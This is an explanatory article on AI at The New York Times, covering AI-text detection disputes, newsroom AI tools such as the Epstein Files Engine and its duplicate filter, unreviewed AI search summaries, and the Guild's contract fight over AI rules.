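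Pangram divides a text into segments, estimates how likely it is that AI wrote each one, and combines the scores to label the text human-written, mixed or AI-generated. Because it analyzes only the finished wording, it cannot determine whether a chatbot drafted a paragraph or rewrote the author's draft, or whether the author, an assistant or an editor used the chatbot. It also doesn't check facts or look for plagiarism.

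Dupré also tested Alpert's other work. Pangram rated more than 90% of the text in several of his 2026 articles as AI-generated, but rated articles from the 2010s, including a 2012 essay for the Times, as entirely human-written. This counts against the idea that his style has always misled the detector. Alpert replies that his writing has changed and that many editors have shaped it. The repeated results add less evidence than they seem to, because a detector that misclassifies his current style would do so every time. The results would justify an editor asking him questions, but they do not prove that he used AI.

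Detectors are more useful for estimating how common AI writing is across thousands of articles. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used Pangram to check 44,803 opinion pieces from the Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal. The 11,862 Times pieces were published between August 2022 and September 2025. Pangram flagged 0.0% of those from 2022 and 2.6% of those from 2025 as partly or wholly AI-generated.

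To estimate Pangram's error rate, Russell and colleagues ran it on opinion pieces published before December 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT. It flagged 5 of 5,029 across the three newspapers, or 0.1%. Pangram would flag 26 of every 1,000 Times opinion pieces from 2025. If the error rate hasn't changed, about one of those 26 would be a false alarm, or about two at the upper end of the study's margin of error. The rate may have risen if people who read a lot of AI text have begun to write like it.

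Some of the researchers behind the study work for Pangram's maker, so a comparison with a rival detector, GPTZero, is helpful. On a sample of 1,000 news articles, GPTZero's labels matched 98% of Pangram's "human" labels but only 78% of its "AI" labels. Russell and colleagues attribute much of the gap to how the two programs treat mixed text.

Mixed text is also the reason to be careful with reports that the Times has published AI-generated articles. Between June and September 2025, Pangram judged about 86% of the flagged opinion pieces at the three papers to be mixed, meaning partly human-written. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, while veteran columnists had a rate below 0.5%, so the Times has some reason to worry more about contributors.

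But contributors probably don't explain all of the results. In the same months, Pangram flagged 1.80% of the Times' news articles, compared with 2.94% of its opinion pieces. The rate for news was 0.55% at the Post and 0.74% at the Journal. Some of the flagged Times articles may have been within the rules, since staff may ask AI to tighten a paragraph, and others may have quoted statements that a source wrote with AI. The figures end before the May 2026 email, so they can't show whether it changed what contributors do.

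Russell and colleagues suggest that newspapers collect a statement about AI use with each submission and that reporters keep notes on how they used AI. Wessling's email did not ask for such a statement. Alpert objects that writers may now have to document their work in case someone accuses them. If an essay is disputed, though, an editor would learn much more from dated drafts than from a detector's percentage.

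## AI tools in the newsroom and AI text shown to readers

The Times promises that a journalist or editor will check AI output before the company publishes or relies on it. With most of its newsroom tools, the journalist who asked for the output checks it. In summer 2026, however, the Times began testing a search page that shows readers AI summaries that no one at the newspaper has read.

### The A.I. Initiatives team and its tools

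Seward's A.I. Initiatives team had eight people in 2025, including four engineers, a product designer and two editors, according to Digiday's *Inside The New York Times’ AI newsroom strategy*. The team usually helps one reporter with an unwieldy set of material, then turns the method into a tool for others. Before the 2024 election, a reporter brought the team 500 hours of leaked Zoom recordings from an election interference group. AI tools transcribed five million words and searched them by topic, because people planning to spread misinformation rarely use the word "misinformation".

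That work grew into Cheatsheet, a spreadsheet with built-in AI. Reporters upload documents or recordings and apply "recipes", tested procedures that translate, summarise or classify the material and put the results in new columns. Cheatsheet labels those columns as AI-generated so that reporters know to verify them, according to Duy Nguyen, an engineer on the team, in *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (2025). One reporter used Cheatsheet on a list of 10,000 people who had registered for a tax cut in Puerto Rico. The results weren't entirely accurate, but they suggested whom to call first, and the reporter could check the facts in those calls.

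A statistic is harder to review. In its entry for a 2026 Online Journalism Award, *The New York Times's A.I. Toolkit for Investigative Journalism*, the Times promises that journalists check "every quote or finding against the primary evidence". It also describes using two image-recognition models to examine 525,000 images in an investigation of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The Times concluded that at least 41% of posts probably contained sexualised images of women. Journalists can hardly have looked at every image, so they would have had to check that finding another way, such as by labelling a sample themselves and comparing their labels with the models'.

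Echo, one of the tools the Times approved in 2025, summarises Times articles or extracts information from them, following a journalist's instructions. For example, an editor can use it to draft a one-sentence summary for a newsletter, then edit the draft before publication. Echo can also process hundreds of articles at once, so Nguyen and a colleague created Stet, a system that scores AI-generated copy against standards written by editors, such as whether a summary conveys the story's main point. Stet scores every summary automatically and gives editors a random sample to read. Editors can tell from the sample whether a set of instructions usually works, but not whether a particular summary they haven't read is right.

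The newsroom also uses outside products, which Seward told the Digiday conference included "pretty much all the commercial AI providers" and open-source models. In NewsGuild's *Inside AI negotiations at The New York Times*, an early 2026 interview, the games editor Isaac Aronow mentioned Google's Gemini and said management was pushing an AI assistant called Glean. Another internal tool, the "Manosphere Report", transcribes and summarises dozens of podcasts and emails the results to journalists. In a Nieman Lab article that Willison (2026) quotes, Seward credited it with an early signal that conservative media were turning against the Trump administration.

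Seward tells staff to be as suspicious of a language model's output as they would be of "a source you just met". He also says the newsroom would never blame AI for an error, because the newsroom is always responsible. But the false Poilievre quotation showed that a warning only works if reporters follow it.

### The Epstein Files Engine

On 30 January 2026, the US Justice Department released about three million pages of records about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier who died in prison in 2019 while facing federal sex-trafficking charges. The release also contained about 200,000 images and more than 1,000 audio and video clips. Two days later the A.I. Initiatives team was running reporters' questions through a prototype search tool, and on 9 February it gave reporters direct access to the finished version.

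Nguyen, Freedman and colleagues (2026), in *Epstein Files Engine*, describe the tool as an agent, a language model that plans and runs searches to complete a task. A reporter types a question in plain English, or just a name. The model translates it into queries in SQL, a standard language for searching databases, and runs them on three collections:

- the January release and earlier Epstein disclosures
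- the Times's own archive
- a feed of headlines about Epstein from other news organisations.

The model then writes a report that cites the documents it found and includes a section on what journalists have already published. The reporter opens the cited documents, checks the report's claims against them and does further reporting before the article runs.

The team cautioned users not to trust statistical claims, to treat the Engine's reports as fallible, and to verify findings against the cited documents and add original reporting.

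By mid-June, more than 100 journalists had asked the Engine 4,500 questions. At least 20 of its roughly 60 reports on particular subjects contributed to published stories, including stories about the departure of Goldman Sachs's top lawyer and the billionaire Leon Black's reliance on Epstein. Many of the unused leads concerned living people and unproven allegations. Nguyen and colleagues say the Times's verification standard worked because it ruled out most leads.

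Reporters rejected some leads, which suggests they were checking them, but they may still have missed mistakes. It is also unclear how many of the 20 stories the Times would have found anyway, because the team did not compare the Engine with a version that lacked the archive and the headlines, or with reporters working without the Engine.

Citations help a reporter check what is in an answer, but not what the Engine left out, so a reporter who verifies every cited page could still miss the most important one.

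### What the duplicate filter may have hidden

The government often released the same page more than once, with a new reference number or as a slightly crooked scan. To find new material, the team built Diff, a filter that compares pages in two ways. For the text, a Google model converts each page into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. For the appearance, the filter records 64 comparisons of brightness between neighbouring points in an image of the page. Pages with similar wording score close to 1 for text similarity, and pages that look alike score close to 1 for visual similarity. For two pages that both have text and an image, the combined score is:

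```
score = (text similarity + visual similarity + 1) / 3
```

The team added the constant 1 so that blank pages would not produce an undefined score. The filter flags a pair as duplicates if the score is at least 0.92, which requires the text and visual similarities to average at least 0.88. For example, two pages with a text similarity of 0.95 and a visual similarity of 0.85 score 2.80 / 3, or 0.933, so the filter flags them. If the visual similarity were only 0.75, the score would be 2.70 / 3, or 0.90, and the filter would not flag them.

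Nguyen and colleagues later tested the filter on the January release. They matched each page with its most similar neighbour, and one person judged a sample of 400 pairs. At the 0.92 threshold, an estimated 28% of the pairs the filter flagged were exact duplicates (precision 0.28), and it caught 86% of the exact duplicates among the matched pairs (recall 0.86). The table also shows results for a stricter and a looser threshold. Its last column applies each precision to the number of pages flagged.

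| Threshold | Precision | Recall | Pages flagged | Flagged wrongly, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 82,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.92 (used) | 0.28 | 0.86 | 630,000 | 450,000 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 2.7 million | 2.5 million |

These estimates are rough. The annotator could not judge 18% of the pairs, mainly blank or fully redacted pages. Depending on how many of those were duplicates, the precision at 0.92 could be from 0.21 to 0.43, before allowing for sampling error.

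The low precision matters because the paper's sample query drops every page the filter flagged. If the Engine's other queries did the same, they may have hidden new material from reporters. This is an inference, since Nguyen and colleagues do not report any story the newsroom missed.

Some of the wrongly flagged pages would have been worth reading, including forms filled in on different dates and copies of the same page with different redactions. One copy may show a name that the other hides. Nguyen and colleagues call the differently redacted pairs the "most useful and easiest to miss" and suggest using the filter to find them.

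Far fewer than 450,000 pages may have been hidden in practice. The filter may have marked only one page of each pair and left the other visible. Reporters could also search the release in DocTools, the Times's document platform, so they might still have found a page missing from the Engine's answer.

Nguyen and colleagues defend the threshold as suited to breaking news, when reporters need to separate new information from many repeats. At 0.97, the filter would have missed about three quarters of the exact duplicates. The team adjusted the threshold by hand in response to reporters' comments on the quality of the answers. That was a sensible way to reduce repetition, but reporters could not tell the team about useful pages they never saw. Listing flagged pages separately might have served reporters better.

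The researchers acknowledge that they tested the filter only after the busiest period of reporting, chose its threshold without labelled examples, and did not compare the combined score with scores based on text or appearance alone. They also checked only each page's closest match, so the recall figure does not cover every duplicate in the release. They say the Engine worked for one investigation but do not present it as a proven method for all journalism.

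### News Agent

In late July 2026, the Times combined the Engine's method with other newsroom functions in an internal tool called News Agent. According to *New York Times folds newsroom AI agents into one tool* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), journalists use it to search the paper's 175-year archive, check copy against the stylebook, draft freedom of information requests and analyse large sets of documents. They can also build their own agents. News Agent suggests instructions for these, and the journalist decides which to use. Everyone must complete training in legal standards before getting access.

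The amount of review needed depends on the task. A reporter can read a draft information request in a minute and correct it before sending it. If News Agent searches the archive and finds no earlier story on a subject, the reporter has no article to check and would have to search another way.

The team has also adapted the Engine's approach for about 155,000 pages of UFO documents from seven countries and for confidential records from Cornell University. The Cornell project seems to conflict with the 2025 ban on entering confidential source material into AI tools. The Times may have made an exception for a system it controls, or may not regard a university's confidential records as confidential source material.

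Rubina Madan Fillion, the team's deputy editorial director, says News Agent is already one of the newsroom's most-used AI tools. That suggests journalists find it convenient, but there is no independent measure of its accuracy. The Times has not disclosed which models News Agent runs on, so outsiders can't rely on published tests of those models instead.

### Search summaries that no editor reads first

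In August 2026, Tani reported that the Times was showing a small group of visitors a new search page that responds to queries with links, excerpts and an AI-generated summary based only on Times reporting. A company spokesperson, Graham James, called the page an "experimental feature" that uses new technology to improve search. Several employees told Tani that the search function needed improvement. Wirecutter had recently begun testing a similar tool, Wirecutter Finder, which gives readers AI-generated summaries and tips based on Wirecutter's recommendations.

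The search summaries meet only half of the 2024 principle on human guidance and review. They draw on published articles, so they start from vetted facts, but no editor reviews them before readers see them.

Starting from accurate articles reduces errors but doesn't prevent them all. For example, the Times might report in March that a mayor denies taking bribes, and in June that the mayor has pleaded guilty. A summary that relies on the March article would be outdated, even though both articles were correct. An editor would probably notice, but a reader who searched to find out what happened might not, unless they opened the links.

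Mistakes in the summaries would also be harder to correct. When an article is wrong, the Times can change it and add a correction for later readers. If the search page generates a new summary for each query, a mistake may be seen by only one person, and the Times needs a saved copy and a way to reach that person to correct it. The Next Web's *The New York Times is testing AI summaries on readers* pointed out in August that the company had not said what happens when a summary is wrong. The company also had not said whether the summaries carry a label, which its transparency principle would seem to require for text written entirely by AI.

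The company could argue that people review the system instead of each summary. Editors could write its instructions, test it on thousands of likely queries and regularly read a sample of its answers, much as they do with Stet. Nobody could approve every answer to unpredictable questions, so this may be the only practical way to run such a page. But it is a weaker safeguard than the one the Times promised, and the company should say so if it takes this approach. Alternatively, editors could approve one summary per article and let the search page choose among them. Readers would lose answers that combine several articles, but an editor would have read every sentence.

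Jim Luttrell, a senior staff editor who chairs the Times Guild's unit at the newspaper, said that AI summaries had made "embarrassing mistakes" every time anyone had used them. That is too sweeping, but the Washington Post's trial of AI-generated podcasts did produce errors and fictional quotes. Tani adds that people who want to discredit the Times could spend all day trying to make the search page produce something foolish.

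Amazon's licence already lets it show summaries of Times articles, presumably without a Times editor reading each one. A listener might blame Alexa for a mistake in one of those summaries, but readers would reasonably blame the Times for a mistake in a summary on its own website.

### The contract dispute

Luttrell's main complaint was that the Times's AI policies are "meaningless" because management can change or violate them as it likes. The Guild, which represents nearly 1,500 newsroom employees, wants AI rules in its contract, where management could not change them on its own.

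In January 2026 the Guild proposed that the Times disclose AI use in stories and let journalists remove their bylines if it did not, according to TheWrap's *AI Emerges as Flashpoint in New York Times Union Talks*. It also asked for 25% of the net revenue from AI licences and for protection against digital replicas of employees, such as an AI-generated video of an editor giving sudoku tips. By August the Guild was asking for 22.5% of revenue from AI training licences and a requirement that people oversee any use of AI. The oversight requirement would make the search summaries impractical.

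Each employee's share of licensing revenue would be modest. If the share applied to all of Amazon's reported payment of $20 million to $25 million a year, the pool would be $4.5 million to $5.6 million, or about $3,000 to $3,750 per member. The real amount would probably be lower, because the payment also covers displaying Times material. Aronow, a member of the Guild's bargaining committee, argues that staff receive a percentage when the Times licenses one of their articles to, for example, a publication in Brazil, but get nothing when it licenses all of their work to an AI company.

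Management rejected the January proposals and instead offered a single paragraph that would create a committee to discuss generative AI. The Guild replied that such a committee already existed, with Aronow as co-chair. Management has since agreed not to make digital replicas of employees without permission.

Marc Lacey, a managing editor, told NewsGuild that the Times favours safeguards but thinks it "imprudent" to write restrictions into a contract while the technology is changing so quickly. On licensing, he said that Times journalists are among the best paid in the industry and that the revenue helps fund the newsroom.

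Lacey has a point about detailed rules, since a contract that named particular tools would soon be out of date, and one that required an editor to approve every AI output might block harmless uses. But the Guild's concern that management could change its policy proved justified. In the same early 2026 interview, Aronow said that management had promised not to put AI-generated text on the website but "could change their minds at any moment". At a bargaining session in July, management announced the test of search summaries. Management may have meant only that it would not publish AI-written articles, but that ambiguity is a reason to put the promise in writing.

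The committee wording in management's offer came from the contract of the Tech Guild, a sister union for the company's technology workers. Aronow said Tech Guild members had found the wording inadequate without a requirement for their consent and strict enforcement. In May 2026 their parent union filed two grievances and an unfair labour practice charge, accusing the Times of using AI to monitor tech workers' performance in violation of their contract, according to Fox News' *New York Times Guild rallies for AI protections and fair contract terms*. The committee evidently did not prevent the dispute, but the contract gave the workers a formal way to pursue it.

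The Times Guild's contract expired on 28 February 2026. In May, a company spokesperson accused the Guild of slowing negotiations, which resumed in August with the AI clauses unresolved. Katz (2026) reported in *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* that Guild members handed out flyers at the newspaper's gala on 17 September. Later that month, AI protections and health care costs were still sticking points, according to *PICKET SIGN OF THE WEEK* (Phillips, 2026). The two sides do not appear to have announced an agreement by early December.
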